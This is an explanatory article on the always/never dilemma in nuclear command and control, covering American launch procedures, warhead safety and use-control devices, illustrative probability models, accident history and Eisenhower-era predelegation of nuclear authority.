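# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons

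## The two demands and the trade between them

The always/never dilemma is a conflict between two demands that a government makes of its nuclear weapons: they must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A coded lock that stops a thief from setting off a bomb also stops a crew that has a genuine order but cannot reach whoever holds the code. Weapons designers, generals and political scientists argued about the balance throughout the Cold War, and the same conflict has come up again with weapons that select their own targets.

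### How an order reaches a weapon

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state decides whether to use nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes a Russian procedure in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff act together.

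*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows an American launch order step by step. A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a menu of prepared strikes and a secure link to the command centers. The president chooses a strike and identifies himself to the officers at the other end with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code proves who he is but cannot launch weapons. The Pentagon's command center then turns his choice into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If they match, the crews unlock the weapons and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two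 minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can call them back once they are launched.

Planners built this system for speed because they expected the order to follow a warning of attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and radars can pick up the missile roughly ten minutes after launch. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russia and half that from a submarine near the American coast. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

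Any link can fail. A sensor may report an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one. The president may be dead, out of reach or without his card. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, Knight-Boyle recounts, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can. An attack may destroy the command centers on the ground, so the United States keeps aircraft ready to take over their work. The message may not get through, since it depends on satellites, radios and relay aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) includes one estimate that the network has 250 separate systems, and American intelligence agencies report that Russia and China are developing weapons that could disrupt or destroy its satellites. Finally, a crew may refuse to launch, or may turn its keys without an order.

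### What each demand asks, and how each can fail

Weapons designers have long used the phrase as a working rule. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary about the American weapons laboratories from 1945 to 1991, takes its title from the assurances policymakers wanted after the Second World War, that the weapons would always work if called upon and would never go off through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described the dilemma as a problem of government in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, which Arceneaux cites. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate, Feaver (2017) called the dilemma central to nuclear command and control.

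The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, states both demands as requirements for a weapon, which must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Feaver states the "always" demand for a whole country, which must be able to present a credible nuclear strike capability to its adversaries even in the most dire circumstances. If a surprise attack kills the president and the missiles stay in their silos because no order comes, the country has failed to meet Feaver's demand even though every weapon has obeyed the Department's rule.

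On the wider reading, "always" can fail in three ways. The weapon may be a dud. The order may be given but never arrive, or it may reach a crew that cannot act on it. Or nobody may be left to give the order, which is the aim of a decapitation attack, one that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Better engineering of the weapon fixes only the first failure. Tougher communications help orders get through, while the death of a leader calls for a successor or for predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance. Feaver uses the phrase "fail impotent" for all such failures. A system with too many safeguards of the wrong sort may fail this way when its builders meant it only to fail safe.

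The US military measures part of how reliably a launch order leads to a detonation. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, which Hayes's institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit the weapon. It also rates the radio link between the airborne launch control aircraft and the missile fields as fully satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96%. A separate figure covers the chance that the warhead then detonates where it should. Strategic Command does not combine this figure with the reliability of the command procedures, so Hayes judges the overall probability that an order leads to a detonation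 to be unknown. To illustrate with invented numbers, if crews receive and carry out 95% of orders and 90% of the weapons then work, the "always" demand is met 85.5% of the time. Even the measured figures probably overstate reliability, since the weapon's figure explicitly excludes the effects of enemy action.

The "never" demand can fail through an accident, theft by an outsider, a rogue officer or a false warning. Arceneaux separates accidental use, which comes from mishandling or poor design, from unauthorized use, in which the people who hold the weapons fire them without permission. He counts as unauthorized use the case of a commander who is about to be overrun and fires before he loses his weapons, though that commander may be loyal.

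The Department of Defense requires that before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a crash or fire, the limit before the enabling signals is one in a million per accident. The American stockpile holds nearly four thousand weapons, so if each only just met the first limit, the chance of any of them detonating in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about four in a million. No figure on the "always" side is nearly as strict. The asymmetry makes sense, because a detonation at the wrong time might start a war, whereas a silo that misses a message weakens a strike only slightly. But these limits cover electronics and explosives only until the right signals go in, so they don't protect against a person who has the signals.

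Suppose sensors falsely report an attack and the president orders a reply. The order is genuine, the codes match and the weapons work. Nobody has broken the rule as the Department words it, yet the result is as bad as anything the rule exists to prevent. Knight-Boyle considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely and sees more danger in use based on miscalculation, which locks and paired keys do nothing to prevent. "Never" has to cover that case too, so it requires that the leader be well informed as well as that the forces obey.

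The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 in Asia Pacific* defines positive controls as the measures that keep weapons always available for immediate use, and negative controls as those that ensure nobody ever uses them by mistake. In American military documents, however, "positive control" can also mean nearly the opposite. In the US Air Force's "positive control launch", bombers took off on warning and turned back unless they received a further order to go on, so the control was a restraint. The Department of Defense also groups "positive control" with safety and security, as something a custodian maintains by securing the weapon.

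### A third demand

A force could meet both demands and still alarm the government that owns it, for example if its weapons never failed, never went off by accident and fired only on a general's own careful decision. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers therefore add civilian control as a separate requirement, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Policymakers wanted elected leaders to have much tighter control over nuclear weapons than they thought necessary for conventional ones, but some of the measures they used made the original dilemma worse. For example, if only a civilian far from the base can release a weapon, an enemy gains more by cutting communications between the two.

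Predelegation affects the three demands differently. It helps "always" because the weapons can still be fired if the leader is dead, but it hurts "never" because it gives more people the power to fire them. Its effect on civilian control is open to interpretation. Feaver and Geers point out that the president writes the conditions and keeps the legal authority, but that in a real crisis practical control would still pass quickly to officers.

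Tightening control from above can also undermine it. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more strictly leaders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find ways around the rules. Leaders may never hear of these workarounds, or may not understand them. They then overestimate how much safety the restrictions provide and cannot tell by how much.

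### The trade in numbers

A simple model shows the trade between the two demands. Suppose that one key launches a missile. When a proper order comes, the key fails to turn 1% of the time because the officer is dead or refuses to turn it, or because the switch has jammed. The chance that somebody misuses the key is 0.1%. Both rates are invented, so any figures calculated from them are hypothetical too.

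Adding a second key reduces either failed launches or misuse, but increases the other, assuming the two keys fail and go astray independently. If a launch requires both keys, a proper order succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the failure rate roughly doubles from 1% to 2%. Misuse then requires both keys to go astray, which cuts its probability a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If either key is enough, a launch fails only when both keys fail, which cuts the failure rate a hundredfold to 0.01%. But misuse of either key is then enough for an improper launch, so that risk roughly doubles to 0.2%.

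Requiring any two of three keys to launch makes both failure and misuse less likely than with a single key. If each key independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail and block a valid order is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Misuse also requires at least two bad keys, so if each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the same calculation gives about three in a million.

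| Rule (illustrative rates, independent keys) | Fails when ordered | Misused |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both of two | 2% | 1 in a million |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 3 in a million |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two of three keys beats relying on a single key on both counts, cutting failure by a factor of more than thirty and misuse by a factor of more than three hundred. Design can therefore improve both "always" and "never", and a gain in one need not mean an equal loss in the other. But a designer limited to three keys still faces a trade. Letting any one key launch gives a failure rate of one in a million and a misuse rate of 0.3%, while requiring all three gives 3% and one in a billion. None of the three settings beats another on both counts. Improving both further takes more keys or better ones, and each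 extra key requires money and people, and often time.

American missile crews work under a rule of this kind. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Knight-Boyle explains that both officers in a crew must turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. The launch would still go ahead if all six officers in the other three crews refused. On the voting rule alone, it takes at least four people to launch the squadron and at least four to stop it, one in each of four crews. If each officer had the invented rates above, a proper order would fail a little less than once in a million times, and the chance of misuse would be around one in a hundred billion. A submarine reportedly needs four officers to take part. If they are treated as four keys that must all turn, the same rates give a failure rate of nearly 4% and a one in a trillion chance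 of misuse, so the submarine rule favours "never" much more than the missile crews' rule does.

Those very small numbers aren't credible, because they assume independence, and people and machines are rarely independent. Suppose one misuse in ten comes from a cause that affects both of the keys that must turn, such as a commander who persuades both officers or a stolen code that works for either key. The chance of joint misuse is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than in the table. Under the same assumption, the chance of failure under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Adding more keys of the same kind would then help little, because it wouldn't make the shared cause any less likely.

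Designers therefore put effort into making safeguards different from one another. The Department of Defense requires two independent "stronglinks" in a weapon's firing system, switches that open only to a particular coded signal, and normally gives them different codes. One signal must come from a human being, while the other usually comes from sensors that recognize the weapon's proper flight path, so the same flaw is less likely to defeat both. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, wants a modernized system to put less emphasis on cost-effectiveness and more on redundancy and avoiding common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several parts together. The problem is harder with people because an enemy can look for a weakness they share. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface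 of nuclear weapons*, observe that a two-person rule forces an attacker to compromise two insiders instead of one. This makes an attack harder, but squaring the probability, as the table does, is wrong if whatever persuades one insider also works on the other.

The most serious shared cause is the order itself. All five crews act on the same message, so a false message that passes authentication would lead every crew in the squadron to turn its keys. Feaver and Geers point out that under predelegation, a commander who can give a legitimate order without hearing from Washington must also be able to make an illegitimate one look authorized to everyone below him. In the American system, the president can give the order without a second vote, however many keys there are further down the chain.

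### When to fire on a warning

That single key-holder may have to decide before he knows whether an attack is real. The choice has a simple structure. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let C_wrong be the cost of firing at an enemy who has not attacked, and C_miss the extra cost of failing to fire when the attack is real. Firing carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because it is a mistake only if the warning is false. Holding back carries an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice only if

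p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold for firing would be 50%. If starting a nuclear war by mistake did 1,000 units of harm and failing to fire in a real attack did 250 (again, invented numbers), the president should fire only if he was more than 80% sure the attack was real.

Even an excellent sensor's warning can be more likely false than true, because real attacks are so much rarer than the sensor's mistakes. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and shows a false one with probability one in 10,000. When it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is only about 9%. If a second sensor agrees, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to 99.9%. The American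 warning system relies on this kind of agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, which the Congressional Research Service calls "dual phenomenology". But if one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that both sources share, the probability when two sensors agree drops to about 49%, far below the threshold.

Shared faults of this kind have happened. On 9 November 1979, the American warning center reported a large Soviet attack that did not exist. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* gives the familiar explanation, an improperly installed training tape. Davis rejects it and, citing records released in 2012, blames a software fault that apparently nobody could reproduce. His version is more worrying because a wrong tape suggests an obvious remedy. *When the World's at Stake* also describes a false alarm over 220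 submarine-launched missiles, caused by a failed 46-cent computer chip.

In a crisis, less evidence is needed to reach the same threshold. If tension has raised the chance of a real attack from one in 100,000 to one in a hundred, a single sensor report that would have implied a 9% probability of attack on an ordinary day now implies 99%. A president who would rightly have waited on an ordinary day would now be past the threshold. Whoever estimates the current danger therefore has as much influence on the outcome as the sensor, and frightened people estimate it badly.

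Much of the argument over American policy is about the size of C_miss, which is easy to overstate. C_miss covers only what the country loses by not having fired in time, chiefly the weapons and command links that the attack will destroy. It excludes the other damage from the incoming missiles, because firing back does not stop them. Missiles in fixed silos make C_miss large, and Knight-Boyle argues that they encourage a use-it-or-lose-it mindset. Submarines at sea make it smaller. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president could decide to delay because bombers can leave their bases early and submarine missiles might survive. If such forces cut C_miss from 250 to 5 in the example, the threshold rises from 80% to 99.5%, and the single report in a crisis is no longer enough to justify firing. Design moves the limit here too, because a force that can absorb the first blow makes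 a mistaken launch less likely and keeps the ability to reply.

Davis would go further. He proposes that the United States assume it could reasonably delay its response to a surprise nuclear attack for many hours, and that it keep launch under attack only as an option in conditions of extreme alert, and even then not as the default. The objection is that the formula covers only the moment of decision, whereas deterrence has to work earlier. As Feaver told the Senate, an adversary who believes that a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a powerful reason to strike early in a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch add that the president can always choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. That is probably right when tensions are low, but it is much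 less reassuring in a crisis, when a single ambiguous signal is most persuasive and the president has less than ten minutes to weigh it.

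## Locks and safety devices inside nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons contain safety devices, which prevent accidental detonation, for example in a fire or a plane crash, and use controls, which prevent unauthorized detonation. Elliott, who studied these devices at MIT, traces several safety features to severe accidents in the 1960s and most control systems to political concerns, such as the possible instability of countries where weapons were stationed.

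Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, draws on three decades of work on weapon safety and describes both safety devices and use-control devices as switches that normally stay open, leaving the firing circuit incomplete. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a wartime target, whereas a use-control switch should close as soon as possible after a proper order arrives, because the weapon is useless until it does. Sandia therefore kept the two in separate hardware and assigned them to separate teams.

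### From removable cores to sealed weapons

In early bombs, the nuclear core was a separate capsule that the crew inserted shortly before use, often during the flight to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon was incomplete until then. When a bomber carrying such a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear detonation was impossible because the capsule was not in the bomb.

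But inserting the core took time that a country afraid of a surprise attack did not expect to have. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, adds that nobody could realistically insert a core into a missile's warhead in flight. From about 1956, the laboratories sealed the core inside the weapon at the factory. The weapon was then ready at once, which was a large gain for "always", but a crash could now involve a complete weapon.

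One-point safety is the first protection in a sealed weapon, and it comes from the physics of the design. A nuclear explosion requires the conventional explosive around the core to detonate in a synchronized way. Crawford (2023) explains that if a fault fires a single detonator, the lopsided blast destroys the weapon instead. Since 1968, the United States has required that if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

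The words "any one point", adopted in 1968, settled an argument about how to calculate the chance of a nuclear yield. Stevens recalls that for one particular point in a design, the estimated chance of a yield was about one in 1,000 if the explosive detonated there. One could still reach one in a million by supposing that an accident had a one in 1,000 chance of setting off the explosive at exactly that point, and multiplying the two. Stevens distrusted this kind of calculation because it does not properly account for the errors in each estimate. The 1968 wording assumes that a detonation has occurred, wherever it starts, so the chance of an accident causing it can no longer be used to lower the result.

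One-point safety hardly affects the "always" requirement, because a proper firing signal sets off the explosive at all its detonation points at once. An accidental explosion can still scatter plutonium.

### Sensors that wait for flight

The next protection is an environmental sensing device, which keeps the firing circuit open until the weapon has gone through conditions that only real use should produce. Crawford's example is the second version of the W25, a warhead for an air-to-air rocket. For a missile warhead, the usual condition is the acceleration of launch. Stevens dates these devices to 1958, and the laboratories and the military added them to existing weapons over the next three years.

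A flight sensor adds a part that can fail, but the missile's own flight supplies its signal, so an enemy cannot disable it by cutting every communications link. Its weakness is that an accident can resemble intended use, especially for a bomb, which is normally dropped from an aircraft.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. One bomb's parachute opened, and it landed with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart on the ground. Neither exploded. Plummer and Greenwood conclude that such accidents often mimic delivery, so a sensor has trouble distinguishing a deliberate release from an accidental one.

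According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the crash, and the kit was waiting for the Air Force to install it. The Air Force then took that type of bomb off deployment until it had finished the work. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that such fixes went into the weapons promptly, and perhaps knew of none when he wrote four decades later.

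### Palomares, Thule and the standards of 1968

Two later accidents did scatter plutonium, though neither produced a nuclear yield. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. All four of its bombs were destroyed, and the cleanup took four months.

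Both aircraft were flying to meet the "always" requirement. Under airborne alert, the Air Force kept loaded bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. It cut these flights back after Palomares and ended them after Thule. Stevens notes that by then missiles had taken over the most urgent targets and the flights looked expensive for what they added, so stopping them weakened "always" less than it would have a few years earlier.

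On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske sent numerical safety standards to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. Walske chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Commission. Wolfgang presents the standards as a reaction to the accidents. Stevens traces them to a bureaucratic discussion that began in 1967, before Thule, because Walske had noticed an ambiguity. A typical requirement limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, but it was unclear what that figure applied to. If it meant per weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance of a detonation somewhere in the stockpile would be about one in 100, which no official could have defended. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per weapon in each accident.

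Walske's letter, which Stevens and Wolfgang both quote, set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation, and the Department of Defense still applies them. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million for each weapon in each accident. The letter defined a normal environment, such as ordinary storage or transport, as one in which the weapon should stay fully reliable. The weapon need not stay reliable in an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash. The limits apply to a missile warhead before launch and to a bomb before its first arming signal. After launch, a missile warhead's limit loosens to one in 10,000 until the final arming signal.

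If each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-billion chance of an unintended nuclear detonation over its lifetime, the chance for the whole stockpile is one in 100,000, which Stevens thought probably acceptable. Accidents would add more risk. A crash like the one at Thule exposes four bombs, and if they only just met the standard, the chance of a nuclear detonation would be four in a million. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had exposed four weapons that only just met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation across all 32 would have been about one in 8,000. The figure of four weapons per accident is invented, and most of the weapons actually involved were older than the standard.

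The definition of an abnormal environment eases the dilemma considerably. A weapon in a burning aircraft doesn't have to work, so engineers could design it to fail. Walske wrote that he understood the new standards would add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons, which was optimistic because nobody yet knew how to show that a weapon met them.

### What happens in a fire or a crash

Testing alone could not prove a limit of one in a million. Wolfgang points out that doing so would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons. Analysis did little better. To try a computer program without using secret information, Stevens's colleagues ran it on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, whose switches resembled those of an early weapon. Even the stove had too many possible failure paths to check.

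Some of the assumptions behind the older analyses were also wrong. Analysts had supposed, for instance, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. According to Plummer and Greenwood, engineers had expected the accident itself to create a safety device. Sandia's tests showed that the plastics around circuit boards can instead char and begin to conduct electricity, creating unintended connections.

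In 1969 Stevens's group stopped trying to predict everything and set out to make one small region of the weapon behave predictably. The idea has three parts:

- The exclusion region is a space inside a barrier that keeps stray energy away from the parts a nuclear detonation cannot do without.
- A stronglink, one of the weapon's two coded switches, is a rugged gate in that barrier. Its code is a pattern of pulses, often 24 of them, that accidents are extremely unlikely to produce.
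- A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early under stress. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators.

In a crash, torn wiring may carry current to places where it doesn't belong. The barrier keeps that current out, and the stronglink stays shut because ordinary electrical power does not contain the pattern that opens it. In a fire, the barrier and the stronglink would eventually fail, but the capacitor that serves as the weaklink melts first and permanently disables the weapon. Designers try to put the weaklink beside the stronglink so that both get the same heat.

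The two stronglinks sit in series and, where possible, use different mechanisms. Wolfgang explains that this design is attractive because engineers can test whether a device fails no more than once in 1,000 times, and two such devices together meet the limit of one in a million if they fail independently.

Stronglinks can make a weapon less likely to work when properly used, which is the "always" side of the dilemma, though the effect is usually small. According to Sandia Lab News (2013), they are meant to improve safety without compromising reliability, and the factory had by then built a thousand of them for a single submarine warhead. But each is a tiny mechanism, partly assembled by hand, that has to move correctly after years of sitting still. With a hypothetical failure rate of one in 1,000 proper uses for each stronglink, two in series would disable about 0.2% of the weapons. Most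 also allow only one try, so a garbled signal locks the stronglink and leaves the weapon a dud. Designers simplified the second generation partly to make it more reliable.

Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager, anticipated this problem in a 1967 letter to the physicist Edward Teller, which Stevens reprints. He wrote that the basic difficulty was that users needed to be able to switch a weapon from perfectly safe to perfectly reliable with very little time and effort. He warned that engineers had already added so many safety components in series that adding more might be counterproductive.

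The B61-5, a bomb for fighter-bombers on alert in Europe, was the first weapon with the new safety hardware. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it lacked the equipment to send the stronglink its signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground when it entered the use-control code, so that the protection would last as long as possible. The Air Force chose instead to keep the bombs on alert without one of their two detonation safety features. This choice is understandable for aircraft that had to leave within minutes, but it gave up much of the device's benefit during the long peacetime wait for which Sandia had designed it.

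### How long the fixes took

The first stronglinks appeared in the early 1970s, but older weapons stayed in service without them. In 1974 Sandia's Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy went to Washington to present their safety concerns, and displayed circuit boards burned in weapons incidents. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, reports that military officials thought the weapons had "enough safety" and resented the laboratories for warning about their own products. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer then at the Pentagon, reportedly answered, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Sandia's film *Always/Never* says only that he found the briefing sobering. Burr admires the film but considers it partly public relations, and its milder account of this episode supports that view.

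The briefing took years to affect the weapons in the field. In 1998, thirty years after Walske's letter, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no stronglinks, because their firing systems left no room for them.

Reducing the spread of plutonium was harder still, because it affected the weapon's size and weight. Between 1968 and 1970 Sandia and Los Alamos studied a "super-safe" bomb with a much stronger case. Preventing the conventional explosive from going off in a crash would have added several inches to the bomb's diameter and made it correspondingly heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not accept. In the 1980s safety experts wanted the Navy's new W88 submarine warhead to use an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Burr explains that the Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have meant a shorter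 range or fewer warheads on each missile.

### Codes for weapons on allied soil

None of these devices would stop a person who had working equipment and intended to use a weapon without authorization. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, though they formally remained in American custody. That December, members of Congress toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later recalled seeing West German fighter-bombers armed with American bombs and guarded by a young American soldier. He asked what the soldier would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

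Earlier that year, Sandia engineers had shown Agnew a switch that closed only on a coded series of pulses. They had been thinking about demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand. A sensor would have no flight to detect, so a code could be used instead. Agnew realized that the same switch could keep an allied crew from using a weapon until somebody sent the code.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The first kits reached Air Force units in Europe in 1961, about seven months after the money became available. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in NATO support roles, with $23 million in funding. Later versions can lock up after several wrong entries, which stops guessing but can also lock out a frightened crew that repeatedly mistypes a genuine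 code.

PALs can also enforce the two-person rule, which prevents any one person from arming a weapon. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes PALs as requiring two different codes, entered at the same time or nearly so. This requirement involves the same trade-off as paired launch keys.

Military officers resisted PALs partly because the locks threatened the "always" requirement. A lock might malfunction or the code might not arrive, leaving the weapon useless in a crisis. Officers also saw the locks as a civilian device that limited their independence. Three official committees studied the question in 1961, and some of their work concluded that guards and fences were enough. According to Stevens, the services insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive" in the original name, "prescribed action link". When Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help with batteries and procedures, they met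 what he calls extreme resentment. Years later the military refused Marvin Gustavson, a weapons scientist at Livermore, clearance for a trip to NATO bases and gave his advocacy of advanced use control as the reason.

The officers were right that a PAL adds a way for a proper order to fail. But it could also help "always" indirectly, by allowing Washington to accept a wider spread of weapons across Europe, which would have made them harder to destroy all at once in a surprise attack. Installation was slow. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several types of battlefield weapon still had no PAL, and it took about two more years to equip them.

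### Submarines and the Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover the Navy's missile submarines, which had no comparable coded controls until about 1997. There was a reasonable argument for the exception. No host army could seize a missile at sea, and a thief could hardly get near one. Messages are also hard to get to a submerged submarine, and an enemy would try to block them. Requiring a code from outside would therefore have added less protection against unauthorized use ("never") than it did on a German airfield, with a greater risk of blocking an authorized launch ("always"). The Navy instead required several officers to act together, which protects well against one rogue officer but not against a crew that agrees to launch without authorization. Under the later arrangement, the crew's launch keys are kept in safes, and what the crew needs to open them comes with the launch order.

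It is still disputed whether the codes for the land-based Minuteman missiles were once set to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, chose the zeros because it feared that the codes would be unavailable in a war. He said that crews confirmed the zeros as part of their checklists until 1977. In a statement to the House Armed Services Committee, reported in 2014, the Air Force denied this and said that nobody had ever used such a code "to enable" a Minuteman.

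The denial does not quite contradict the claim, because a code could have been set to zeros for years without anyone using it to enable a missile. But the Air Force named Blair and plainly meant to reject his account. Burr quotes a 2014 email in which Blair complained that *Always/Never* had left out "the lack of locking codes on Minuteman missiles until 1977". If Blair was right, the missiles' lock was ineffective, because everyone it was supposed to stop already had the code.

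### Which devices force a choice

Safety devices interfere little with the "always" requirement if they need no outside signal or receive one during normal use. They interfere more if they use up time or payload, or depend on a person who may be dead or out of reach.

| Device | What proper use requires of it | Cost to "always" |
|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | The explosive fires in step | Almost none |
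| Weaklink | It has not overheated or broken | Almost none outside an accident |
| Flight sensor | The weapon is launched or dropped | Small: one more part must work |
| Stronglink | The right pattern arrives from the crew or the flight sensors | Small, if the aircraft or missile can send it |
| Harder-to-detonate explosive | No extra signal | Shorter range or fewer warheads |
| Removable core | The crew inserts it | Large when warning is short |
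| Two-person rule | Two people act together | Either can block the order |
| PAL | A code arrives from higher authority | Large if communications fail |

Engineers can measure how often a stronglink sticks and then build a better one, but they can't measure in the same way how often a PAL code will arrive in a war, because that depends on whether leaders and radio links survive enemy attempts to destroy them. Giving commanders the codes in advance removes the wait, but the lock then can't stop those commanders from using the weapon without authorization.

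## Who may order nuclear use when the leader cannot

Starting in 1956, five years before the first coded locks reached the field, American presidents gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. They did so because decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leadership, could keep the whole arsenal from firing without destroying a single weapon. This predelegation is an organizational answer to the problem, because someone who may survive the attack already has the president's permission.

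The permission had to come from the president because Harry Truman had claimed the decision for himself. After the bombing of Nagasaki he barred further atomic attacks without his express approval, and in 1948, as Burr (2025) recounts, he refused to turn the weapons over to the Pentagon. Dwight Eisenhower later moved most of them into military hands, so he had to decide what officers could do with them if they lost contact with Washington. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Smithsonian Magazine that Eisenhower's officials feared a Soviet surprise attack more than a rogue general.

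### What Eisenhower authorized

Eisenhower started with air defense. On 18 April 1956 he authorized the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. Advance authority was always easier to justify for defensive weapons. Feaver and Geers point out that an air defense missile is useful only for the short time its target is within reach, so waiting for an order could make it worthless. A mistake might also matter less, since the warhead would explode mainly over the United States or Canada, while an offensive weapon would explode on enemy territory and greatly increase the pressure to escalate. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained many of the documents, Eisenhower considered advance authority much less serious when the targets were military and some distance from civilians.

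A second authorization, on 22 May 1957, also allowed nuclear use against attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It would take effect only after the Pentagon had written detailed instructions that the State Department accepted and the president approved, which took until 1959. The rules were still essentially the same in 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarized them for President Lyndon Johnson.

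| Attack | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory | Make every effort to reach the president |
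| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory | Make every effort to reach the president |

A commander had to keep trying to consult only as long as doing so was consistent with preserving his command.

Eisenhower said that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The 1957 authorization allowed the Pentagon to extend authority as far down as the commander of a numbered army, fleet or air force. But in December 1958, Eisenhower insisted on giving specific approval before any officer at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, received it.

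The instructions covered both the president's death and cases in which he was alive but could not decide in time. They applied whenever "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly did not allow a specific decision by the president, and a commander overseas could then act without one to avert a catastrophic defeat. They made little distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. As Burr explains in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), the American commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

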